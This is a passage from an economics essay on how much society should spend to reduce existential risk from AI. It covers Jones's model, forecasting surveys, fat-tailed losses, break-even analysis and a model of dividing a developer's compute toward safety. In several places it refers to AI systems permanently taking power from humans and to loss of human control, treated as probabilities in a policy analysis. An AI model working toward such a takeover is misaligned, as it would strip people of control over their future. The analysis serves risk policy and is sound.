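δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub> + φδ<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−α*x*</sup>.

Without spending, the risk is δ<sub>0</sub>. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, δ<sub>0</sub> is 1 percent and half of that is removable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Spending a second year's worth would lower it to 0.625 percent.

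Jones makes two adjustments that lower the amount society should spend. First, the danger arrives in ten years, when a 40-year-old who now has 40 years left will have only 30, so the value of life falls from $10 million to $7.5 million. Second, as people give up consumption, each dollar they still have matters more to them. Even so, in the baseline case society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year.

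| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
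| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share of that risk from 0 to 100 percent, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. Spending a year's GDP removed between 0 and 99 percent of the removable risk. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. When Jones raised the maximum risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

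As in the Gordon–Loeb model, the best amount to spend can be zero when the risk is small or when spending does little to reduce it. The drop to zero can be abrupt. In the model, the best amount is 7.2 percent of GDP if spending a year's GDP would remove 20 percent of the removable risk, but zero if it would remove only about 15 percent. Nobody can estimate the effectiveness of AI safety spending precisely enough to tell those two cases apart.

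### Ten years of spending and one year of cost

The baseline result looks too high by Jones's own standard. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life, or about a quarter of the cost.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of time units in the March 2025 version. The model counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but compares the value of life with a single year's consumption. Neither Lashkari nor Judith Chevalier, another economist who discussed the paper, raises this point. The abstract of Jones's final version, published as a book chapter, still says that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

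Counting the cost of all ten years has the same effect on the best share as dividing the initial risk by ten. Every result in the table, including the baseline, then falls to zero. The 15.8 percent would be right for an initial risk of 10 percent, and a risk of 5 percent would justify spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year. These risks match the median estimates of existential risk in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, which were 5 or 10 percent depending on the question, though experts disagree widely. Jones's model can therefore still support very large spending, but not from a 1 percent risk unless spending reduces risk more effectively than the baseline assumes.

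The low case still supports some spending, but a smaller amount. Lashkari restates it as 0.01 × 1% × $10 million, or $1,000 per person, which comes to $340 billion for 340 million Americans. Jones's slides from August 2025 describe *x* as a "one-time investment", which suggests treating this as the total for the whole period. Spread over ten years, it would be $34 billion a year, or about 0.11 percent of GDP. The corrected baseline gives zero, and the low case gives more because it assumes that the first dollars are more effective. At $340 billion, the baseline's risk function implies an effectiveness of about 0.004, less than half the 0.01 that Jones presents as a low value.

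### From a share of GDP to a share of AI spending

A small share of GDP is large compared with what AI developers spend. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 and Anthropic's compute spending at its third-quarter pace total about $90 billion. Goldman Sachs estimates that expanding AI will cost $7 trillion over five years, or an average of $1.4 trillion a year for the whole industry.

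| Spending on AI risk | Share of US GDP | Dollars a year | Compared with OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute | Compared with industry expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low case, spread over ten years | 0.11% | $34bn | 0.4 times | 2% |
| Amount Jones calls easy to justify | 0.33% | $100bn | 1.1 times | 7% |
| Jones's 1 percent | 1% | $310bn | 3.4 times | 22% |
| Low case, repeated every year | 1.8% | $560bn | 6 times | 40% |
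| Average of the simulations | 8.1% | $2.5tn | 28 times | 180% |

Lashkari put AI investment at about 1 percent of US GDP in 2025. Spending Jones's 1 percent on safety would therefore have meant about a dollar for every dollar invested in AI. That ratio falls as AI investment grows.

Jones's amounts in the table are for a whole society, not shares of a developer's own budget. Society could meet them through taxes, through the companies or by accepting slower progress, and Jones asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund the research. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to provide $100 billion a year between them, they would have nothing left for other compute. Providing the $34 billion would take more than a third of their compute budget, but it would be a charge of only about 2 percent on the whole industry's expansion.

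Estimates of the shortfall also depend on what counts as current spending. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025; an OOM is a factor of ten) estimates global safety spending at just over $100 million in 2024 and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. That multiple is now badly out of date. Anthropic's safety research compute alone probably costs more than $1 billion a year, so $100 billion is less than 100 times what one company spends.

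### Adding concern for other people

The results so far assume that people value only their own lives. Jones then adds what the paper calls modest altruism by counting one future generation as large as the present population. Its members are newborns, so Jones values each life at twice that of a 40-year-old. The best share to spend rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP, and the average across the simulations rises from 8.1 to 18.4 percent.

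Altruism matters even more when the model includes ten years of costs. It then raises the baseline's best share from zero to about 5 percent of GDP a year. A person who cares about the next generation could therefore support a large program that a purely selfish person would reject, even if the two agreed about the danger.

Another extension of Jones's model uses foreign aid to estimate altruism. Governments already give up some income to save strangers abroad, and preventing extinction would protect those strangers too. Giving their lives the weight implied by aid budgets raises the low case from 1.8 percent of GDP to about 4 percent. Under this approach, voters would only have to be consistent with what they already pay for. But governments also give aid for diplomatic and commercial reasons, so aid budgets are a rough measure of how much people care about foreign lives.

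*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similarly large figure for a planner acting on everyone's behalf. Even at the low risk estimates associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, about 1 percent, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to eliminate the risk. Because this figure is the value of complete safety, it offers little guidance on how much to spend on research that might remove only a small part of the risk.

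### Whether the money would work

The effectiveness of spending is the weakest input in Jones's model. No data support the assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Jones's simulations account for this uncertainty by treating every value from 0 to 99 percent as equally likely, but giving low values more weight would produce more runs in which the best amount to spend is zero, and a lower average.

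A break-even calculation doesn't require guessing the whole curve relating spending to risk. Spending $100 billion a year for ten years costs $1 trillion. At $10 million per life, the program breaks even if it saves 100,000 American lives in expectation, which means lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points, from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. Jones's baseline function gives a reduction of only about 0.01 points for that money, so the program would have to work about three times as well as the baseline assumes. This seems possible, since a sensible program would fund the best projects first, but nobody has shown it.

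Shulman and Thornley apply the same kind of test to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Using the lowest official value of life, $7 million, and discounting heavily because the benefits come later, they value this at $646 billion, well above the package's cost. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

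AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of that package over the decade. At Shulman and Thornley's values, the benefits would cover this cost if the spending lowered the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. The spending averages at most $1 billion a year, a hundredth of Jones's $100 billion. People who list specific projects arrive at much smaller budgets than people who start from the value of the lives at stake. This gap supports the objection that the field could not absorb such large sums. Good researchers take years to train, and a sudden increase in funding could go to weak projects or to work that mainly makes models stronger. Jones's risk function excludes that last possibility because in it, more spending always makes people safer.

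Spending on AI risk can grow faster than the supply of safety researchers, for two reasons. First, compute can absorb money much faster than hiring can, especially if AI agents do a growing part of the research. Second, "spending" in Jones's sense includes income that society gives up. Most of the 4 percent of GDP in the pandemic comparison was lost activity, not purchases of masks and vaccines. If a slower pace of AI development cost the economy $100 billion a year, that would count as $100 billion of spending, even with no additional safety researchers. Jones's August slides list slowing down as a possible strategy, along with focusing on narrower AI for uses such as medical research.

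That second reply makes the result harder to use. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the danger also affect how AI develops, so a government can't neatly separate safety spending from the choice of how fast to develop it. The 0.33 percent of GDP in Jones's recent talk could mean a research budget larger than OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending combined, or a modest delay in the benefits of AI with little new research.

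The absorption objection applies most strongly to spending $100 billion next year, and much less to a budget that starts at a few billion dollars and grows as researchers find projects that work. Jones's model can't show how fast to increase that budget, because the model includes only one spending decision and no chance to learn along the way.

### Cheaper ways to save lives

A reader of Impatient_Longtermist's post objected that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, about 1/2,000 of the $10 million in Jones's calculation. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones is addressing governments, which routinely use the $10 million figure to judge policies that protect their own citizens. The objection also mistakenly compares the cost of saving a life with the most that a government should spend to save one.

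If spending $1 trillion on AI safety lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 8 million of the world's 8 billion people in expectation, at $125,000 each. That is cheap by the standards of US regulation but 25 times GiveWell's figure of $5,000 per life. To match GiveWell's figure, the program would have to lower the risk by 2.5 points, which is impossible if the risk is only 1 percent. A $10 billion program could match it by lowering the risk by 0.025 points.

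So the objection is strong for a donor who values all living people equally and is deciding where to give the next million dollars, but weaker for a government choosing between AI safety and ordinary consumption. The charities that save lives most cheaply also could not absorb $1 trillion. At $5,000 per life, they would have to save 200 million people, more than three times the number who die each year from all causes.

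Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that $10 million per life is the right value to use for extinction. Agencies derive it from risks such as car accidents, where the people who pay get most of the protection. To apply it to extinction, Jones has to assume that losing everyone is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier looks at what the United States has paid to prevent asteroid strikes, which could also kill people everywhere. A generous estimate is $3 billion for roughly halving the risk of a strike that devastates the country. Over ten years, this saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation, so the government has acted as if each were worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's baseline. With that value, optimal spending in the baseline is zero, even before any correction for the ten years of costs.

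The low asteroid budget may show only that governments neglect rare dangers. Chevalier acknowledges this possibility, noting that the public finds small probabilities hard to judge, and accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly more against AI risk. Countries outside the United States and Europe also free-ride on asteroid defense, spending almost nothing on it though they all benefit. A country that spent 1 percent of its GDP on AI safety would likewise protect everyone else for free, and its rivals could respond to the reduced risk by speeding up their own AI development.

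## Putting a value on rare and extreme losses

Jones's model needs a probability that AI will kill everyone, and there is no historical record from which to estimate it. Insurers, by contrast, can price fire insurance because thousands of houses burn every year.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. Suppose frontier AI has existed for ten years. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 26 percent a year, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of getting through all ten years without one, so the record alone isn't enough to confidently rule out a risk that high. It is also a poor guide to next year's risk, because next year's models will be more capable than any so far.

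Small differences in the probability matter because the loss is so large. If each life is valued at $10 million, the loss of the whole US population (about 330 million people at the 2020 census) comes to $3.3 quadrillion, more than 100 times the country's annual GDP. A 0.1 percent risk of that loss is an expected loss of $3.3 trillion, and a 1 percent risk is an expected loss of $33 trillion.

Analysts sometimes break the event into steps and estimate the probability of each. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, did this for a catastrophe in which AI systems permanently take power from humans by 2070. He gave six steps probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, each assuming the earlier steps had happened. Their product is about 5 percent. It would fall to 1.6 percent if every step were 10 points less likely, and rise to 13 percent if every step were 10 points more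 likely (with the last capped at 100). If the catastrophe is valued as the loss of every American life, the expected loss ranges from $53 trillion to about $420 trillion. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

### How far forecasts differ

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 to try to narrow the disagreement, and reported the results in 2023. The 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, made forecasts alone and then in teams, and the organizers rewarded persuasive arguments. The median AI expert still gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38 percent for the median superforecaster.

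In 2023 the institute had a smaller group discuss the question for several weeks. By the end, the median estimate was 20 percent among those worried about AI and 0.12 percent among the skeptics. The two groups were much closer on the chance of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, which they put at 40 and 30 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, which matters a great deal for this year's budget.

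The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. When the institute asked college graduates for the probability of extinction from AI as a percentage, their median answer was 2 percent. Other graduates, who saw examples of rare events such as death by lightning and were asked for odds, gave a median of about 1 in 30 million.

| Who answered | Chance of catastrophe from AI | Expected loss in the US at $10m a life |
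|---|---|---|
| College graduates, asked for odds | 1 in 30 million | $110 million |
| Skeptics in the 2023 discussions | 0.12% | $4 trillion |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% | $12.5 trillion |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 3% | $99 trillion |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023, median | 5% | $165 trillion |
| The same researchers, mean | 14.4% | $475 trillion |
| Worried group in the 2023 discussions | 20% | $660 trillion |

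These rows are not strictly comparable, because the survey of AI researchers covered the next 100 years and counted permanent and severe loss of human power as well as extinction, while most of the other forecasts ran to 2100. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' 3 percent is about 0.4 percent per decade, less than half the risk in Jones's baseline. Anyone who expects the danger to peak in the next few years would put much more of the risk in the first decade.

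The largest sums are also more than people could pay. At $10 million a life, a 20 percent risk of death comes to $2 million per American, far more than most people own. A value based on small risks therefore can't simply be multiplied up to large ones.

A government that consults several forecasters must also decide how to combine their answers. The simple average of 0.12 and 20 percent is about 10 percent. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, a method that many forecasters prefer, gives 1.7 percent. The expected loss is about $330 trillion with the first method and $56 trillion with the second.

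Track records have not settled who is right. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The tournament's median expert had expected this in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figure, since they underestimated AI progress the most. But the institute found no clear link between participants' short-term accuracy and their concern about extinction. Forecasts from 2022 are now useful mainly as history, though they show how little months of argument can change people's minds.

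### When the expected loss has no limit

Uncertainty about the size of a loss can be as troublesome as uncertainty about its probability. The best-known argument for this comes from climate economics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2008) showed that under certain assumptions society would pay an unlimited amount to protect itself against a catastrophe, a result he called the dismal theorem.

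Let *C* be future consumption as a multiple of today's. In a common model of risk aversion, the value of one extra future dollar is proportional to *C*<sup>−η</sup>, where η measures how strongly people dislike risk. With η equal to 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. The amount that people would give up now to guarantee one more dollar in the future is

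*M* = β × E[*C*<sup>−η</sup>],

where β discounts the future and E is the average over all possible outcomes. *M* is finite only if terrible outcomes become unlikely faster than an extra dollar becomes valuable in them.

That condition holds if the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve and forecasters know how widely outcomes vary. Suppose one standard deviation is a halving of consumption. An outcome six halvings down is then about 245 times less likely than one five halvings down, and this ratio grows with each further halving. An extra dollar is only four times as valuable after six halvings as after five, so the worst outcomes add almost nothing to its average value.

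Forecasters estimate the spread from limited data and may have underestimated it. Accounting for this possibility replaces the bell curve with a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme outcomes are much more likely. With about ten observations, an outcome six halvings down is only 4.5 times less likely than one five halvings down, and the eleventh halving is only 2.6 times less likely than the tenth. From the seventh halving on, the value of a dollar rises faster than the probability falls, so each further halving adds more to the average than the last, and *M* is infinite. With more data, this would begin at a later halving, but *M* would still be infinite.

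The Yale economist William Nordhaus accepted the mathematics but questioned how often its conditions hold. Nordhaus (2010) wrote that the expected loss is indefinitely large only under "limited conditions" on uncertainty and risk aversion. The tails must be fat enough, and the value of a dollar must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus found the second condition implausible because it implies that people would give up nearly everything to avoid a minute chance of having nothing, which they don't do when facing the risks of asteroids or crossing the road.

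The amount people would pay to remove a rare risk depends heavily on the worst outcome the calculation allows. Suppose η is 2 and there is a one-in-a-million chance that consumption falls from $56,000 a year to some very low level. The table gives the share of their consumption that people would pay to remove that chance.

| Consumption in the worst outcome | Fraction of today's | Share worth paying |
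|---|---|---|
| $560 a year | 1/100 | 0.01% |
| $56 a year | 1/1,000 | 0.1% |
| 6 cents a year | 1/1,000,000 | 50% |
| Less than a hundredth of a cent a year | 1/1,000,000,000 | 99.9% |

No one could live on 6 cents a year, so the last two rows describe death. People accept small risks of death for modest sums, so an analyst can bound the result by treating death as a finite loss, as Jones does. The analyst can also cap the value of an extra dollar or cut off the distribution at some worst case. Robert Pindyck of MIT showed that if the value of an extra dollar is capped, fat tails do not necessarily justify more spending than thin ones.

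Weitzman responded in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). His strongest argument is that a bound removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on where the analyst sets the bound, and there is little evidence about where it should be. Weitzman (2011) was "far more committed" to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its technical details. This seems the right way to read the theorem. It doesn't justify unlimited spending on AI safety, and if it did, it would also justify unlimited spending on several other dangers. It does show why an analysis that leaves out the worst outcomes, or chooses a worst case for convenience, can be badly wrong.

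For AI, the choice of bound is partly moral. The $3.3 quadrillion figure covers only Americans alive today. Before discounting, adding one future generation of the same size, with each of its lives counted twice as in Jones's extension, would triple the figure, and adding ten would multiply it by 21.

Fat tails also matter for disasters well short of extinction. Suppose AI accidents costing at least $1 billion happen once a year on average. Counting losses up to $3.3 quadrillion, the expected loss is about $15 billion a year if accidents ten times as large are ten times as rare, under $6 billion if they are about 16 times as rare, and over $75 billion if they are about 6 times as rare. To tell these cases apart, an insurer would have to learn whether accidents costing at least $10 billion happen every 6 years or every 16, which could take decades of stable conditions, and AI changes far too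 fast to allow that.

### Several catastrophes and one budget

Governments also have to guard against pandemics, nuclear war and other disasters. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) proved that comparing the cost and benefit of preventing each one separately can give the wrong answer. Even if preventing each catastrophe is worth more than it costs, society should not necessarily prevent them all.

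The reason is that large programs make people poorer, so each one raises the real cost of the next. In Martin and Pindyck's model, *w* is the share of consumption that people would permanently give up to avert a catastrophe, and τ is the share that averting it would cost. For η above 1, they convert these into

*B* = (1 − *w*)<sup>1−η</sup> − 1 and *K* = (1 − τ)<sup>1−η</sup> − 1.

The benefits *B* add up across catastrophes, but the costs multiply. The best set to avert is the one with the highest value of

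(1 + sum of the *B*s) / (product of the (1 + *K*)s).

Suppose there are three catastrophes, people would pay 20 percent of consumption to avert any one of them, and averting each one costs 15 percent. With η equal to 2, *B* is 0.25 and 1 + *K* is about 1.18 for each. The last column below shows the net gain as an equivalent permanent rise in consumption.

| Number averted | Most that people would pay | Cost | Net gain |
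|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 15% | 6.3% |
| Two | 33% | 28% | 8.4% |
| Three | 43% | 39% | 7.5% |

Each program passes its test alone, and the three pass together, but society does best by carrying out only two. Adding the separate values would suggest that people would pay 60 percent of consumption to avert all three losses, but the true figure is 43 percent.

This problem is serious for budgets the size of Jones's and negligible for small ones. If averting each catastrophe were worth 1 percent of consumption, averting all three would be worth 2.94 percent instead of 3. Shulman and Thornley's package against AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear war costs less than $40 billion a year, or about 0.13 percent of US GDP, so they can safely add up the benefits. But if a government spent Jones's simulation average of 8.1 percent of GDP on AI and the same on each of the other two threats, consumption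 would be 24 percent lower than with no programs. With η equal to 2, an extra dollar of consumption would then add about 47 percent more to welfare than if AI were the only threat, so all three programs should be smaller than separate calculations suggest.

Deadly risks also interact in the opposite direction, so that removing one makes it more valuable to remove another. If AI and nuclear war each had an independent 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving both would be 81 percent. Removing one danger would raise that chance by 9 points, and then removing the other would raise it by 10, because the people saved from the second danger would no longer face the first. This effect is small when the risks are small, and at probabilities near 1 percent, the cost of large programs matters much more.

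### Choosing without an agreed probability

One way around the disagreement is to estimate the loss first and leave its probability open. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has long required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. An insurer can work out what it would owe after a given attack on a given building without knowing how likely the attack is. A similar exercise for AI might start with a week-long failure of a regional power grid.

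Terrorism insurance also shows the limits of this approach. RAND wrote in July 2026 that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, many people feared private insurers would stop covering terrorism because they could not judge the type or scale of future attacks. RAND sees similar uncertainties in AI. Congress kept the terrorism insurance market going with a program in which the government shares large losses, and capped the program's total at $100 billion a year. Insurers therefore price losses only up to a limit, and others bear the most extreme losses.

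Break-even analysis also works without an agreed probability. RAND set out its logic for AI in October 2025, asking what must be true for prevention, mitigation and response to be worth their costs. In March 2026, RAND researchers applied it to a $10 billion national program in *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*. According to a public discussion page from Society Speaks, *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), they examined whether a major investment could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

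A $10 billion program breaks even if it reduces the probability of a loss by $10 billion divided by the size of that loss. The last two columns of the table show what fraction of the danger the program would have to remove to break even.

| Loss if the disaster happens | Break-even cut in its probability | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10 points | Impossible | Impossible |
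| $1 trillion | 1 point | All of it | Impossible |
| $5 trillion | 0.2 points | 20% | Impossible |
| $33 trillion (1% of Americans die) | 0.03 points | 3% | 30% |
| $3.3 quadrillion (all Americans die) | 0.0003 points | 0.03% | 0.3% |

For extinction, the program has to lower the probability by only about 1 in 330,000 to justify its cost. The skeptics in the 2023 discussions put the risk at 0.12 percent, so they would have to believe that the program removes 0.25 percent of it. The worried group put the risk at 20 percent and would have to believe that the program removes only about 0.0015 percent of it. Both groups could support the program even though their estimates differ by a factor of more than 160. Someone who put the risk at 1 in 30 million could not, because even eliminating it would be worth only $110 million.

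The program could also pay for itself without preventing any disaster. If businesses adopted AI sooner because it was more trustworthy, and that raised US GDP by 0.03 percent for one year, the extra output would about equal the $10 billion. If safety requirements instead delayed useful products, that loss would count as part of the program's cost.

Break-even analysis is better for testing a proposed budget than for finding the best one, because a $10 billion program could repay its cost even if the last $5 billion achieved nothing. Break-even analysis also shifts the argument from the probability of disaster to the effectiveness of research, which is just as hard to measure. That shift still helps, because a government can learn something about effectiveness from small projects but can't run experiments to find the probability of extinction.

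Minimax regret is another rule for choosing without probabilities, which selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost, given how things turned out. Suppose AI turns out to be either harmless or dangerous. If it is dangerous, the remaining losses will be $1 trillion with no safety spending, $300 billion after spending $10 billion, $150 billion after $50 billion, and $110 billion after $100 billion.

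| Safety spending | Regret if AI is harmless | Regret if AI is dangerous | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $800bn | $800bn |
| $10bn | $10bn | $110bn | $110bn |
| $50bn | $50bn | $0 | $50bn |
| $100bn | $100bn | $10bn | $100bn |

Under minimax regret, the government would spend $50 billion. A government that minimized its expected cost would spend that much only if it thought AI had more than about a 27 percent chance of being dangerous. At 2 percent, it would spend $10 billion. Minimax regret can therefore lead to heavy spending against a danger that nearly everyone considers unlikely. The result also depends on which outcomes the analyst includes. If the dangerous case were ten times as costly, spending under the rule would be $100 billion, so the analyst needs a plausible worst case just as much as in Weitzman's calculation.

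Some decisions depend much less on the probability. Gan tests a plan that takes extra safety compute from customers and uses more of it early on. The plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent, depending on how dangerous developing AI at full speed is assumed to be. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also takes compute from capability research. People whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of three could therefore agree on where to get the compute, even if they disagreed about how much the effort was worth.

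## Dividing a developer's compute between safety, capability research and customers

The plan at the end of the previous section comes from a model Gan built using shares of compute instead of sums of money. The model estimates how much a larger safety share would reduce risk and what customers and capability research would lose. It doesn't identify the best share, because it doesn't assign a value to avoiding a catastrophe.

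### How the model works

The model covers the same dangerous period as Gan's model of racing developers, from automated software engineering to AI that surpasses human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The developer's compute doubles every six months, so it has eight times as much at the end. It divides that compute into shares for capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*):

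*x* + *s* + *i* = 1.

At full speed the shares stay at 50, 5 and 45 percent.

Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over the period at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*),

where *K* is the developer's total compute and φ(*F*) is how productive research is with the current model. In the baseline, φ rises tenfold by the end, because better models speed up research.

Halving capability research's share of compute delays the finish by about 4.1 months. With *K* doubling every six months, √*K* doubles every twelve, so the research done by month *t* is proportional to 2<sup>*t*/12</sup> − 1. A developer at full speed finishes in month 18, when this expression equals 1.83. A developer with half the research share works at 71 percent of that pace, so it finishes when the expression equals 2.59, in month 22.1. Without compute growth, the delay would be 7.5 months.

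Safety knowledge, *S*, grows at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = σ × [½ + ½√(*s*/0.05)].

The first half of the bracket represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as lessons from models already in use. The second half depends on the safety share. With σ at 0.086 a month, a month of work at a 5 percent safety share removes about 8 percent of the hazard at every later date.

The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is

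λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × *e*<sup>−*S*</sup>.

The first term, *h*, is state risk, the danger per month of having a model that capable in the world. The second, *k*, is step risk, the danger of each gain in capability. A slower developer takes the same steps but spends more months exposed to state risk. Slowing down therefore helps only if the extra time produces enough safety knowledge. Adding up λ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>.

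### What a larger safety share buys

Doubling safety research's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth (½(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.207). Even giving safety research all of the developer's compute, 20 times its starting share, would make learning only 2.7 times as fast.

| Safety share | Speed of learning (5% share = 1) | Months of work to halve later hazard |
|---|---|---|
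| 5% | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 14.8% | 1.36 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 2.08 | 3.9 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.9 |

In Gan's main case, a regulator lets customers lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of their services over the 18 months. Service value grows with the square root of compute, so cutting customers' compute by 22 percent causes that loss. Their share of the developer's compute falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, and safety's share rises to 14.8 percent. Capability research keeps its 50 percent, so new capabilities are not delayed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

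The 14.8 percent follows from the limit Gan chose for lost services. The marginal rule can test whether a higher limit would be worthwhile. Suppose the services would be worth $200 billion over the 18 months at full speed. The last column of the table below shows how much a catastrophe would have to cost to justify each increase over the row above.

| Service value lost | Customer share | Safety share | Chance of catastrophe | Break-even cost of a catastrophe |
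|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 5% | 75% | – |
| 11.5% | 35.2% | 14.8% | 57.7% | $130bn |
| 34.5% | 19.3% | 30.7% | 40.9% | $270bn |
| 69.1% | 4.3% | 45.7% | 31.2% | $710bn |

A permanent loss of human control would surely cost more than $710 billion, so these figures support a safety share far above 14.8 percent. The conclusion would hold even if the full-speed risk were 5 percent instead of 75 percent. The first increase would then lower the risk to 3.1 percent and pay for itself if a catastrophe cost about $1.2 trillion.

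However, the model does not include prices or revenue. A company that cut its customers' share of compute to 4.3 percent would lose much of the income that pays for its chips, but in the model its compute would keep doubling every six months. The larger shares would therefore probably need outside funding.

### Spending the compute early or late

The same sacrifice by customers lowers the risk more if the developer does most of the extra safety research early. One of Gan's plans devotes 25.8 percent of compute to safety for the first 30 percent of the rise in capability, then 5 percent, and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 52.1 percent. The twelve-stage plan from the previous section lowers it to 51 percent. That plan starts with more than a third of compute in safety and returns to 5 percent halfway through the rise in capability. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, a constant share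 lowers it to 16.3 percent and the twelve-stage plan lowers it to 13.8 percent.

The early period takes up most of the time, because capability rises slowly at first. At full speed, capability passes 30 percent around month 12 and 50 percent around month 15. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, so the developer does most of the extra safety research before its models become very dangerous. By month 18, the later 5 percent is about one and a half times as much compute as 25.8 percent was at the start.

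Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the remaining danger. Customers also lose less when the developer takes compute from them at the beginning, when the models are weaker and it has fewer chips. In the baseline, safety's share of compute could grow relative to the customers' share only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the period.

The main argument for waiting is that better models could make safety research much more productive. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a later pause can be worth more for this reason. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) tests the idea with a 12-month pause that moves capability research compute to safety. If knowledge keeps its value, the best time to pause is at the start, even if safety research becomes three times as productive later. That pause lowers the chance of catastrophe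 from 75 to 15 percent. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless by the end, the best time to start is month 9, but waiting until then lowers the remaining risk only from 30 to 27 percent.

A donor deciding when to fund safety research has another reason to wait, since unspent money can earn a return. A developer can't save this month's chip time, though it will have more chips later. In Gan's baseline, those extra chips don't speed up safety research, because learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not on the total amount. If learning grew with the amount, the case for starting early would be weaker.

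### Whether customers or capability research should give up compute

Extra safety compute could also come from capability research. Relative to the 14.8 percent plan, each percentage point moved from capability research to safety delays the finish by about three days, but it removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers because safety knowledge has more time to build up before each new capability arrives.

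But taking compute from capability research makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free when the research ends. How much they lose depends on how much of that compute they can use. If they can use all of it, their share rises to 95 percent when the research ends, so the delay does more harm than taking compute for safety from customers. If they can use none of it, their share is 45 percent after the research ends, and taking the compute from capability research does less harm. Gan notes a warning in Anthropic's filing that leased or dedicated infrastructure may not suit its needs well, which might happen to chips bought for training.

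The loss is the same whether the compute comes from customers or capability research when customers would get 63.5 percent of compute after the period. Customers have 35.2 percent just before it ends, so a rise to 63.5 percent would increase the value of their services by √(63.5/35.2) − 1, or 34 percent. If finishing would bring a gain of more than 34 percent, the compute should come from customers. The 64 percent discussed with Anthropic's accounts is a different figure, capability research's share of compute during the period.

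The threshold moves a great deal when the assumptions change.

| Change from the baseline | Threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on how much freed compute customers can use |
| Capability research has 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
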